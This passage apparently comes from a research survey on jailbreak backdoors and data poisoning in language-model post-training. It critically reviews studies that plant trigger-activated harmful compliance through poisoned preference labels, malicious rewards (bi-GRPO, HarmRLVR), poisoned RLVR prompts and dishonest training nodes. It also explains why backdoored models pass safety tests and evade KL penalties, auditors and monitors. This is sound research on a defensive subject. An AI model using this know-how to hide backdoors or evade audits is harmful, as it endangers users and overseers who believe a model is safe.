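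Finally, a backdoor may respond to inputs that never appeared in the poisoned data. Fu and colleagues used sentences stating the current year as triggers. They poisoned the examples labelled 2024 and 2025 and left those labelled 2022 and 2023 clean. The trained models also behaved badly when the prompt gave the year as 2026 or 2027, but not when it gave 2020 or 2021. In another test, paraphrases of a trigger sentence were much weaker than the original. On Llama-3-8b, the original lowered a helpfulness score by 48 points, while six paraphrases lowered it by between 2 and 19. An auditor who tries a phrase close to the true trigger may therefore see only a small effect and dismiss it as noise.

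### Triggers defined by meaning

A data filter can search for a fixed trigger word. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead used an angry tone as the trigger, which people can express in many ways. They aimed to make the model comply with violent requests when the user sounded angry and behave normally otherwise. They generated more than 5,000 angry expressions with GPT-4.1 and used some of them to poison 1% or 10% of the preference data. They then tested the models on angry expressions that had not appeared in training.

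Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 71.7% of violent requests containing angry expressions it had not seen in training when the poisoning rate was 1%, and to 85.6% when it was 10%. Models trained at the same two rates with the fixed trigger word from Rando and Tramèr's experiment gave harmful answers to 47.8% and 51.2% of these requests. Those models had learned a different trigger, so much of their compliance probably came from weak safety training. The main comparison does not include a model trained without poison, which would help show how much.

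Another weakness is that the models also gave harmful answers without the trigger, to between 12% and 28% of normal inputs across the main experiments. A developer would probably notice this, or at least decide that the model needed more safety training. The results support the claim that a backdoor can generalise across many expressions of the same emotion, but they are less convincing as evidence that a backdoor can be hidden in an otherwise safe model.

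The attack also worked with PPO. For Gemma-2B, harmful answers to unseen angry triggers fell only slightly, from 61.7% under DPO to 57.3% under PPO with 1% poison, and from 76.0% to 69.2% with 10%. Even the fixed word produced harmful answers 62.5% of the time under PPO with 1% poison, a much smaller share of poison than Rando and Tramèr's 5% threshold. The results are hard to compare directly because Dutta and colleagues used different models, counted harmful answers instead of averaging reward scores, and targeted only violent requests. Rando and Tramèr had already found that a narrower topic needed less poison.

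Unlike a secret word, a trigger based on tone is one that ordinary users can set off by accident, including the angry people with violent intentions whom Dutta and colleagues had in mind. In simulated conversations where the model refused a violent request and the user replied angrily, the backdoor activated within three attempts 75% of the time. Accidental use creates more opportunities for harm, but it also means the developer could find evidence of the backdoor in ordinary conversation logs.

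### Feedback from users

Users who rate a chatbot's answers have less control than a labeller in a simulated dataset, because they cannot write the answers or edit the stored data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user could still poison a model. Reinforcement can only strengthen answers the model produces, so the user wrote prompts that led the model to give either a true or a false answer with roughly equal probability, then upvoted the false one.

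The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. They used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from individual answers marked good or bad. Before the attack, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on how the user had worded the prompts.

Results were much weaker on open questions. At the same level of poisoning, the model did not repeat the invented facts, and even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it repeated them in only 16% of answers. The exception was insecure code, which appeared in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts its knowledge. With DPO, the model chose the false answer in only 11% of multiple-choice questions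 and gave it in 5% of open answers. The researchers call these effects comparable to KTO's, but the figures are much smaller.

The attack used no trigger and did not target refusals, so it was not a jailbreak backdoor. To adapt it, a user would first have to get the model to comply with harmful requests, perhaps with a jailbreak prompt, and then reward the compliance in a way that tied it to a trigger. Compliance is closer to the insecure code than to the invented facts, because the model can usually already produce it. The adaptation is therefore worth testing, but the experiment provides no evidence that it would work.

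### Does a larger dataset protect?

Collecting more honest labels weakens an attack that needs a fixed share of the data, but not one that needs only a fixed number of false labels. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share matters more, but they varied the amount of poison within one dataset and did not test larger ones. Hillel and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their test with false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training. However, the test was multiple-choice, and the model was already inclined to make the mistake.

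Theory distinguishes between adding comparisons and changing existing ones. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds poisoned pairs needs a number that grows in proportion to the original dataset. Changing existing labels is harder to analyse, but the DPO loss has a helpful property. Let $z$ be the expression inside $\sigma$ in that loss, which measures how strongly the model favours the chosen answer. Swapping the labels changes $z$ to $-z$, and the loss becomes

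$$-\log \sigma(-z) = -\log \sigma(z) + z.$$

A false label therefore adds exactly $z$ to the loss. In the paper's simplified models, $z$ is a linear function of the model's parameters, so each false label pushes training in a fixed direction with a fixed strength, and the pushes from several labels add up. Large neural networks are not linear in this way, but the result still suggests why a small set of well-chosen labels can do more damage than the same number chosen at random.

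*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO designed to withstand a limited number of swapped labels. A developer who used one would still have to estimate how many labels an attacker might control. Until experiments test an actual jailbreak backdoor at different dataset sizes, developers should not rely on a large dataset alone for protection.

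### Training platforms that change the labels

The company that runs the training software can alter comparisons after honest labellers have finished. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, built a platform that finds comparisons about a chosen subject in a customer's preference data and swaps the labels on only those comparisons. A customer working on an unrelated subject would get normal results, which makes the tampering harder to discover.

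The test used 6,192 comparisons, a quarter of which contained hate speech, from a project meant to reduce such speech. The platform swapped the labels on 25% to 100% of the hate-speech comparisons, or roughly 6% to 25% of the whole dataset. With all of them swapped, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 59.1% in one small reward model and from 66.7% to 63.4% in another. With 25% swapped, accuracy fell by about two points and one point respectively, which a customer could easily mistake for normal variation between training runs.

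Entezami and Naseh then used the poisoned reward models to train three versions of GPT-2, all with fewer than a billion parameters, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. The distribution of scores shifted even when the platform had swapped only a quarter of the targeted labels. The attack had no trigger and the researchers did not report an attack success rate, so the experiment shows that a platform can undermine safety training but not that it can plant a jailbreak backdoor. But a malicious platform would be better placed to plant one than Rando and Tramèr's labeller, because it could add triggers to the prompts, choose which comparisons to alter and control the PPO run.

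## Attackers who control the reward or the training run

Someone who retrains an open model and publishes the result controls the weights, the reward and the KL penalty. In experiments on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, researchers in this position planted jailbreak backdoors that worked on at least 98.9% of the harmful requests in every test set. Without the trigger, the models still refused most of the same requests. A simpler attack removes refusals altogether. It needs very little data, but ordinary safety tests detect it.

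### Rewarding the difference between two answers

Ji and colleagues built their attack, bi-GRPO, on GRPO's group comparisons. For each harmful request, the model writes one set of answers to the original request and another to a copy that contains the trigger. A safety classifier marks each answer as safe or unsafe, and the reward depends on the pair of answers. It is highest when the model answers the original safely and the triggered copy harmfully, and lower when the model refuses both or complies with both. The attacker supplies only the requests and doesn't have to write harmful answers or train a reward model. Ji and colleagues used 1,000 requests from the same Anthropic data as Rando and Tramèr.

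Pairing helps because the two prompts are identical except for the trigger. An update that makes the model more willing to answer a triggered request is likely to make it more willing to answer the plain version too. If the run scores answers singly, on unrelated requests, it corrects this spillover only when a similar plain request happens to come up. With pairs, the spillover lowers the score immediately. Since the rest of the request is the same, the model has to learn to use the trigger to distinguish when its answer should be harmful and when it should be safe.

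Ji and colleagues checked this by removing the paired parts one at a time. When they kept the paired sampling but scored each answer by itself, the triggered ASR settled at a lower level. When they also stopped sampling in pairs and added the trigger to requests at random, the model did worst at switching between complying when the trigger was present and refusing when it was absent. They counted a request as a success only if the model did both, and the full method scored much higher on this measure.

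Pairing may also help the attacker get a first compliant answer from a model that always refuses. In ordinary GRPO, such a model's answers all get the same score, so it learns nothing from them. Ji and colleagues appear to calculate advantages over the triggered and plain answers together. If so, a refusal with the trigger scores below a refusal without it, and training makes triggered refusals less likely even before the model has complied once. An auditor therefore can't rule out this kind of attack by showing that the original model always refused.

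### How well the backdoor worked and how well it hid

With the trigger, the attack success rate was between 98.9% and 100% for all three models on all five test sets. The rates without the trigger matter more for detection, and the table gives them for each original model and then for its backdoored version.

| Test set | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Anything-Now | 5.6% → 3.1% | 13.2% → 2.3% | 7.3% → 0.5% |
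| Do-Not-Answer | 0.3% → 0.2% | 5.3% → 0.0% | 2.6% → 1.5% |
| Addition | 1.1% → 12.1% | 29.0% → 7.9% | 6.8% → 11.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.3% → 0.3% | 22.6% → 0.6% | 4.8% → 3.9% |
| AdvBench | 0.0% → 0.9% | 9.8% → 0.2% | 0.2% → 3.7% |

In 12 of the 15 cases, the backdoored model gave unsafe answers less than 5% of the time. The three exceptions were all on Addition, a set of misuse requests. An auditor who compared the backdoored Llama model with the original would see an elevenfold rise in unsafe answers on Addition, but no such rise if they tested only on Do-Not-Answer.

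The backdoored Qwen2.5-7B was safer than the original on every set, because the attack also rewards refusals when the trigger is absent. A publisher could truthfully advertise it as having better safety scores than the original. So a good score on an ordinary safety benchmark, even one better than the original's, is no evidence against this kind of backdoor.

The main results don't include the original models' answers to prompts with the trigger. The omission probably matters little here, because the main trigger was a short word like the one Rando and Tramèr used, which had no effect on models without a backdoor.

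The backdoor also worked on requests well outside its training data. When Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B only on requests about non-violent crime, the triggered ASR was above 96% in nearly all of the ten categories of harm they tested. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor for murder had carried over poorly to other topics, but they worked through a poisoned reward model and had to leave the KL penalty in place. Ji and colleagues' attack also worked with two other triggers, a random-looking string and a run of punctuation marks, so an auditor can't limit a search to real words.

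To do much damage, a backdoor must also produce harmful answers that are usable. Five experts compared the answers from bi-GRPO with those from three older attacks, and the majority preferred bi-GRPO's in 75% of comparisons. GPT-4 preferred them in 79%. The older attacks were weak competition, though. Ji and colleagues' version of Rando and Tramèr's attack often produced a single word and won none of the human votes. It also gave unsafe answers to between 33% and 84% of requests without the trigger, whereas Rando and Tramèr's own models had stayed about as harmless as before. The bi-GRPO reward was also higher for long answers when the trigger was present, which may have influenced the judges. It was higher for short answers when the trigger was absent, so unusually terse refusals might be a sign of the backdoor, though an honest developer could prefer them too.

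### Removing refusals without a trigger

*HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), presented in July 2026 at ACL, a major conference on language processing, used reinforcement learning to remove a model's refusals for all users, with no trigger. The training used 64 harmful prompts across 16 kinds of harm, with no answers supplied. The model wrote its own answers, and a second language model scored each one by how fully it met the harmful request. The scores had five levels, so a partial or hedged answer could score higher than a flat refusal in the same group. GRPO therefore had better-scoring answers to reinforce even in models that almost never complied in full.

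The experiments covered five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. An attack counted as successful only if the answer received the highest harmfulness rating. The average attack success rate was 96%. Four of the models had started at 10% or less on both test sets. The fifth, a DeepSeek model without dedicated safety training, had started between 24% and 34%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts, with harmful answers written by an uncensored model, produced an average success rate of 85%.

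The models kept most of their other abilities, so a developer who tested only capabilities would find little wrong with most of them. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose slightly for Llama-3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and by more than eight percentage points for the DeepSeek model. It fell only for Llama-3.1, from 81.0% to 75.3%. Scores for ordinary conversation hardly changed.

With only ten prompts instead of 64, the attack's ASR for Llama-3 was still 89%. Microsoft (2026) reported the same weakness under the name GRP-Obliteration. Changing what GRPO rewards can remove a model's safety training, starting from as little as one unlabelled harmful prompt. According to SC Media's *Single prompt can undermine AI safety, Microsoft researchers find*, one prompt did this to 15 models. An auditor therefore can't dismiss a suspicious set of prompts just because it is small.

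Two existing defences did poorly. T-Vaccine is meant to make a model resistant to harmful fine-tuning before its release. With the 64 prompts, it lowered the ASR of harmful SFT by 14.7 points but that of the reinforcement learning attack by only 6.7. On a larger set that was nine-tenths harmless, the attack's ASR rose slightly. SafeLoRA works after training by forcing the weight changes back towards a direction thought to be safe. At its stronger setting, it reduced Llama-3's average harmfulness rating from 4.96 to 3.33 on a scale from 1 to 5, still far above the model's original 1.15.

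### Why the KL penalty was a weak defence

Liu and colleagues' attack still worked on Llama-3 with a KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to a reference model that refuses. They left the penalty out of their main attack, and without it the ASR on Llama-3 was 97%. The ASR was 94% when they added the penalty to the training loss, as GRPO normally does, and 87% when they subtracted it from the reward instead. The untouched model's ASR was 2%.

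Their measurements suggest that the penalty for diverging from the original model did so little because the attacked model barely diverged. On harmful prompts, its token probabilities had diverged from the original's by an average of only 0.03, compared with 0.18 after harmful SFT.

A small average can still hide a complete change of behaviour if a few tokens account for most of it. Suppose training raises the probability of two tokens at the start of a 300-token answer from 1% to nearly 100%, and leaves the rest alone. Each of the two contributes about $\ln 100$, or 4.6, to the divergence, and the average over the answer is

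$$\frac{2 \times 4.6}{300} \approx 0.03.$$

Those two tokens might determine whether the model starts to refuse or comply, after which it continues much as the original model would have from the same opening. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that safety training changes a model's preferences only superficially.

The comparison covers a single model and no backdoors. A heavy enough penalty would also prevent any change, including the improvements an honest developer wants. Ji and colleagues removed the penalty on the grounds that triggered prompts need a large shift in behaviour, but their ablation did not test whether removing it was necessary. The penalty could protect a model only if somebody other than the attacker sets it, such as the operator of a training service. The low divergence also matters to auditors, because a published model may have lost its refusals even if its outputs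 stay statistically close to the original's.

### An attempt to reverse the damage

Liu and colleagues also tried to repair attacked models with the same 64 prompts by reversing the reward, so that refusals scored highest. This cut the ASR from 29% to 0.4% on the DeepSeek model that had never had dedicated safety training. On the attacked Llama-3, the ASR barely changed, from 96.9% to 96.5%, while benchmark accuracy dropped from 81% to 53% and the conversation score from 7.7 to 2.7 out of 10.

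They describe this as a fundamental asymmetry in which reinforcement learning can remove safety training but can't restore it. The experiment supports a narrower claim. If an attacked model complies fully 96.9% of the time, all four answers will be fully harmful in about 88% of groups of four, and those groups give GRPO no learning signal. At the DeepSeek model's starting rate of 29%, this would happen in fewer than 1% of groups.

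*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) found this problem in models that nobody had attacked. It trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts with a reward that marked each answer only as safe or unsafe. As the answers within each group grew more alike, the learning signal faded, even where unsafe behaviour remained. The paper offers a method for recovering the signal, so the obstacle may be how GRPO compares answers rather than lasting damage to the model.

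The missing signal doesn't explain why Llama-3 lost so much of its ability, which suggests that something else went wrong in that run. Liu and colleagues did not report trying SFT on written refusals, which would give the model the safe answers it no longer produced by itself. Their result is good evidence that reversing the reward is an unreliable way to repair the model, but not that the damage is permanent.

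### What unconditional removal implies for backdoors

HarmRLVR suggests that training a model to comply with harmful requests, which is one part of building a jailbreak backdoor, is easy. After training on a few dozen prompts with no example answers, a model that almost always refused such requests can come to comply almost always, with little loss of other abilities. An attacker who rewards compliance only on prompts with a trigger applies the same training pressure to those prompts.

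HarmRLVR provides no evidence about the harder part of planting a backdoor, which is keeping the model's refusals when the trigger is absent. The weaker variants of bi-GRPO suggest that this takes more than a changed reward. The figures of 64 prompts and one prompt are therefore not estimates of how much data is needed to plant a backdoor.

A standard set of harmful requests would also immediately expose a HarmRLVR model, or any other model stripped of its refusals, but the bi-GRPO models would pass. (Lai and colleagues similarly note that random sampling easily reveals their hidden tool-call backdoor if it fires on every input.) Unconditional removal is therefore mainly a danger when the person training the model wants it to be harmful, while a backdoor also threatens people who want a safe model and believe they have one.

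### Services that train on a customer's reward

Both attacks require a way to change a model's weights. Ji and colleagues conclude that their method is impractical for closed models, whose developers don't share the weights. Reinforcement fine-tuning, which some cloud providers sell, is a partial exception. The customer uploads prompts and supplies the reward, usually called a grader, and the provider runs the training, so the customer can shape the model without seeing its weights. The attacker could be the customer, a member of its staff or a contractor who writes the grader.

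OpenAI is closing its service. New organisations lost access on May 7, 2026, and OpenAI says remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning worked only with o4-mini, a reasoning model scheduled for shutdown on October 23, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists o4-mini and, by invitation only, GPT-5. Amazon, by contrast, extended its Bedrock service to open-weight models in February 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026). AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B. Anyone can download the last two and train them privately, so for those models the service mainly adds convenience.

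Providers restrict the form of a grader more than its purpose. Microsoft accepts text comparisons, a prompt to a judging model, or Python code that runs without network access. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists similar limits at OpenAI, which did not allow humans or other companies' models as graders. On Bedrock, customers can use their own program to compute the reward. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models* says they have flexibility in how the program evaluates answers, and AWS's *Access and security for open-weight models* covers the permissions needed to run it. None of these guides describes a check on whether the grader rewards harmful answers.

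The documented checks apply to the data and the finished model. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes automated screening of the training and test prompts. OpenAI then tests the trained model in 13 safety categories and blocks its deployment if too many answers in any category fail. It also runs safety screening on models saved when a customer pauses a job. Microsoft has described similar checks for fine-tuning in general. Harmful training data makes the job fail, and the finished model must pass a safety evaluation before deployment.

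Amazon's position is less clear. An April 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* mentioned fine-tuning jobs that fail because automated tests find answers that break the model provider's terms. An October version for AWS's European cloud omits this, though that doesn't show the tests have stopped.

These checks should stop an attack like HarmRLVR, whose prompts are openly harmful and whose finished models fail almost any safety test. A jailbreak backdoor would be harder to catch, because the model could appear as safe as before in a safety test that doesn't include the trigger. Prompt screening would then be the main barrier, since bi-GRPO also trains on harmful requests. The graders that OpenAI and Microsoft describe score one answer at a time, so an attacker could not directly copy bi-GRPO's paired reward but could still use the weaker variants that score answers singly.

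A provider could close much of this gap without judging the customer's code, because it has the prompts, sampled answers and scores during the run. It could pass the answers through a safety classifier and stop any job in which harmful answers repeatedly score higher than refusals. This would catch even a reward that favoured harmful answers only when the trigger was present, as long as the classifier recognised those answers as harmful.

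## Poisoned prompts in training with verifiable rewards

RLVR uses a program to check answers, so it has no preference labels for an attacker to corrupt. It still needs prompts, and poisoned prompts alone can plant a jailbreak backdoor. When researchers added 200 of them to a set of 8,000 mathematics problems, without tampering with the checker, the average ASR across five models rose from about 14% to 71%.

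### Why RLVR looked safe

RLVR seemed safe from attacks on preference labels because it uses no human opinions that an attacker could falsify. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied attacks on several training stages but left GRPO out of their experiments for this reason, calling it "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction".

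That is correct for preference labels. But the protection comes from the checker, and GRPO works with any source of scores. The HarmRLVR attack, for example, ran GRPO with a language model as the judge. Even with a proper checker, the prompts and reference answers often come from outside. The argument also doesn't cover backdoors already in the model, which Lai and colleagues showed an unpoisoned reward can strengthen. Sanderson and colleagues assume a central training run on trusted machines, and they name training spread across untrusted computers as an exception.

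### How an honest checker rewards compliance

Guo and colleagues did not change the checker or the reference answers. Each of their poisoned prompts combines a harmful request with a problem that the checker can mark, and is worded to lead a model that refuses the request to stop without solving the problem. A refusal therefore scores 0, while an answer that complies and also solves the problem scores 1. The checker marks only the solution, and always correctly. But because the compliant answers in a group score higher than the refusals, GRPO makes all their tokens more likely, including the harmful ones.

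The score does not depend on the harmful text. A model that solved the problem would earn full marks even if it ignored the harmful request or answered it with something vague and useless. The attack works only if the model follows the arrangement set out in the prompt.

### Where the first compliant answers come from

A reward can strengthen compliance only if some of the sampled answers comply. Guo and colleagues repeatedly sampled safety-trained models' answers to harmful requests and found more harmful behaviour as they drew more samples. Safety training had made harmful answers rare but had not eliminated them.

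Reinforcement learning routinely draws many samples. Suppose a model complies with a poisoned prompt 5% of the time and solves the attached problem 60% of the time. If the two are independent, 3% of its answers do both and earn the reward, and a group of 16 answers has about a 39% chance of containing at least one rewarded answer. GRPO gives rarer successes a larger advantage, so it reinforces compliance most strongly at the start of training.

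*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) applies the same limit to wrong reference answers, which it sorts by whether the model can generate them when sampled. Ordinary reasoning training also seems to work largely on rare outputs. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that RLVR's gains come from changes to a minority of tokens, and that its updates concentrate on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The opening tokens of a compliant answer also have low probability in a model that usually refuses.

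If safety training made harmful answers rare enough, it could leave the attack with nothing to reward. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, found evidence of such an effect in experiments with no attacker or trigger. They used GRPO to train 11 chat models on conversations with simulated users. Half of these users highly rated answers that pleased them in the short term, even if the answers encouraged a harmful habit such as drinking.

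When the model played a therapy chatbot, most of the larger chat models learned to please these users without encouraging much harm. The researchers then trained two base models without safety training, each with about 7 billion parameters. Both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harmful behaviour. The protection therefore came from safety training and not from size alone.

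This protection was not dependable, though. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters showed no increase in harmful behaviour during the first half of training, then a sharp rise that took it past the two smallest models in its family. The 4-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models all began with no measured harmful behaviour, and testing 100 answers from each starting model did not reliably predict how harmful it would become. In two other settings, a general advice chatbot and political questions, larger models became more harmful than smaller ones.

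In these experiments, a safe answer could also score well by pleasing the user with warmth or questions. Guo and colleagues designed their prompts so that refusing would lower the reward, which tests the filter more directly.

### What 200 poisoned prompts did

Guo and colleagues trained five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three kinds of task: 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions and 10,000 programming problems. They added 200 poisoned prompts each time, equal to between 1.5% and 2.5% of the original set. They also trained clean models on the same problems without the poison. These are the results for mathematics:

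| Model | ASR, original | ASR, clean training | ASR, poisoned training | Task accuracy, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1% → 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7% → 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5% → 68.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3% → 21.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9% → 38.1% |
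| Average | 13.9% | 15.3% | 70.9% | 50.9% → 51.2% |

Science and programming gave similar results, with average ASRs of 66.8% and 69.3% after poisoned training, compared with about 15% for the clean models. The models learned their tasks equally well with and without the poisoned prompts.

The backdoor barely showed in safety scores when the trigger was absent. Guo and colleagues used a score that gives credit for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The poisoned mathematics models averaged 30.4 and the clean ones 30.8. The original models scored 32.9, so most of the small decline came from ordinary mathematics training. All these scores are surprisingly low for models that are supposed to refuse normally, so the comparison between models is more informative than the scores themselves.

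According to the paper's abstract, the trigger "degrades safety performance by an average of 73%". This figure is closer to the poisoned models' final ASR than to the rise in ASR, which was 57 percentage points on mathematics. Part of the rise comes from the trigger's wording, which makes even an unpoisoned model somewhat more compliant.

The ASR is generous because it counts a request as a success if any of eight sampled answers is harmful. A request that gets a harmful answer 10% of the time would count as a success 57% of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average score for harmful behaviour rose from 0.05 to 0.35, which is probably closer to what a user who asked only once would see. The answers may also be less useful than the ASR suggests. On the StrongREJECT test set, one judge counted 72% of triggered requests as successes, but a score that accounts for how specific the answers are was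 only 39.5 out of 100. This fits the attack's design, since the checker doesn't reward harmful detail.

Someone who knew the trigger could also combine it with ordinary jailbreak methods such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. On one test set, PAIR succeeded on 49% of requests against the original Qwen2.5-7B and on 89% against the backdoored version with the trigger added.

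### Why more honest data did not help

The number of poisoned prompts mattered more than their share of the dataset. When Guo and colleagues kept the number constant and varied the amount of ordinary data, the ASR stayed much the same. Training on the 200 poisoned prompts alone gave an average ASR of 69.2% on mathematics, so adding thousands of ordinary problems did not weaken the attack. Rando and Tramèr had concluded that the share mattered more in RLHF.

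Guo and colleagues attribute this result to reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting, but a simpler explanation may also apply. If a run makes a fixed number of passes through its data, the model trains on each poisoned prompt the same number of times, regardless of how many clean problems the data contains. Clean mathematics problems also don't teach the model to refuse triggered requests. A run that included safety training might therefore give a different result, and so might one with millions of prompts.

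The small share of poisoned prompts helps to hide the attack. Average reward and entropy (a measure of how varied the model's outputs are) followed the same course as in clean runs. Even if the reward on the 200 poisoned prompts rose from 0 to 1, the average over the whole mathematics set would rise by less than 0.025.

### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues compared their attack with SFT poisoning by training Qwen2.5-3B with each method on poisoned data alone. They tested both resulting models on ordinary harmful requests and on two less familiar kinds of task, harmful jobs for AI agents and harmful programming.

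| Training | Poisoned examples | ASR, ordinary requests | ASR, unfamiliar tasks | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.9% | 21.7% | 45.6 |
| SFT | 50 | 67.4% | 27.4% | 44.5 |
| SFT | 100 | 76.6% | 32.8% | 43.2 |
| SFT | 200 | 78.8% | 38.9% | 42.7 |
| RLVR | 200 | 68.9% | 81.9% | 45.5 |

On ordinary requests, SFT did about as well with 50 examples as RLVR did with 200. On unfamiliar tasks, the SFT backdoor was much weaker, and the model also lost some general ability. Guo and colleagues think that SFT memorises particular prompt-answer pairs, whereas RLVR strengthens a variety of harmful behaviours the model already has. This agrees with Rando and Tramèr's finding that a backdoor planted by SFT alone did not carry over to new topics.

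The comparison is not entirely fair, because the two attacks used different triggers. The SFT trigger was a single made-up word, while the RLVR trigger was a long set of instructions that may itself have helped on unfamiliar tasks. Testing both methods with the same trigger would show how much of the gap comes from the training. The finding that reinforcement learning preserves ability has more support. *Bait* (2026) reports that several studies with malicious rewards found harmful reinforcement learning more destructive than harmful SFT, because the model stays capable enough to do what it is asked.

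Guo and colleagues also repeated Rando and Tramèr's RLHF attack with 5% of the labels poisoned. It produced the weakest backdoor of the three methods.

### Reasoning models and the long trigger

Guo and colleagues found that the attack also works on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model that thinks at length before answering and so might have been expected to recognise the trigger and disregard it. The model's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 22.5% to 84.2% after poisoned mathematics training and to 79.6% after poisoned programming training.

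The ASR was 83.0% when the reasoning was under 500 tokens and 87.0% when it was over 1,500. The researchers conclude that longer reasoning amplifies the attack, but a four-point difference is weak evidence for that, especially as some requests may need longer answers. It is better evidence that longer reasoning did not protect this model. The harmful text often came at the end of a long stretch of legitimate reasoning, where a monitor that reads only the start of an answer would miss it.

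The attack's main weakness is its long trigger. A backdoor planted by SFT can use one short word as its trigger, but this attack needs lengthy instructions to make the reward depend on compliance. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the length makes the trigger easier to detect, even when an attacker disguises its style. They also consider the method impractical for other kinds of backdoor, such as one that changes how a model classifies text.

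### Tolerance of wrong answers is a different matter

Researchers who call RLVR robust often mean that a model still learns when some of the reference answers are wrong. Some earlier studies reported large gains from training sets whose answers were supposedly all wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked one of these sets and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were correct. They removed the problems with correct answers and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining 12,769. Its accuracy on a standard mathematics test was 9% lower than with clean data, and no better than when training rewarded only the format of the answer.

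*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found more reassuring results. Performance usually stayed close to normal with up to 30% of the answers wrong, though the limit varied widely. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on mathematics and science but deteriorated at 50% on graph problems. This partly agrees with Zhu and Kang, who also measured a loss of only 1.5% when 10% of the answers were wrong.

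*Rate or Fate?* (2026) offers a simple way to predict the effect of a checker's mistakes:

$$J = \text{share of correct answers accepted} - \text{share of wrong answers accepted}.$$

A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.7 (0.9 − 0.2). If $J$ is positive, the checker's errors mostly slow learning down. If $J$ is zero, further training doesn't improve the model, and if it is negative, further training makes the model worse.

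This debate has little bearing on Guo and colleagues' attack, which doesn't require wrong answers. Even a perfect checker, with a $J$ of 1, would reward compliance on the poisoned prompts. Correcting every reference answer will probably make the model more accurate, but it won't affect the backdoor.

### Answers from untrusted computers

Some projects run GRPO across many computers, called nodes, which may belong to different people. Each node generates answers and shares them as text, and every node then scores the pooled answers and trains its own model on them. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) showed that someone who controls one node can poison the models on the others by sharing correct solutions with unwanted text added. The checker gives the answer full reward because the solution is correct, and GRPO reinforces every token of the answer, including the added text.

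Guo and colleagues' attack is limited by what the model samples during exploration. In this attack, the dishonest node writes the text itself, so the honest models need not produce the behaviour on their own. The filter that Eshuijs and colleagues describe depends on a model learning from its own answers, but here the model also learns from answers that an attacker wrote.

In the main experiments, one of four nodes was dishonest and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. Blagoev and colleagues tried four additions:

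- An irrelevant phrase appeared in almost all of the honest models' answers within about 40 rounds of training.
- A false sum, in which two and two make five, reached about 90%.
- Code that imports a software library the attacker might own appeared in just over half of the programming answers.
- Needlessly long solutions more than doubled the length of the honest models' answers.

The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters, and withholding the reference answers from the nodes did not prevent them.

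The share of dishonest nodes an attack needs depends on how the nodes divide the work. When every node contributed a few answers to each prompt, the attack failed if that share was very low. When each node answered its own prompts, an attacker controlled whole groups of answers, and reducing the share of dishonest nodes made little difference.

None of these additions was a jailbreak, and none depended on a secret trigger. To plant a jailbreak backdoor this way, an attacker would also need the honest nodes to train on harmful requests containing the trigger, which the experiments did not test. The experiments do show that an attacker can teach the model something else even when the checker judges every solution correctly.

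Blagoev and colleagues found that a KL penalty was not enough to stop the attacks, and tested two other defences. In one, which works only when all the nodes hold the same model, each node checks whether every token in a shared answer was among the 50 most likely at that point under its own model. This blocked the phrase and the imported library. It did not block the false sum, because "5" was a plausible enough next token, or the long solutions, because the attacker had taken them from the model's own output.

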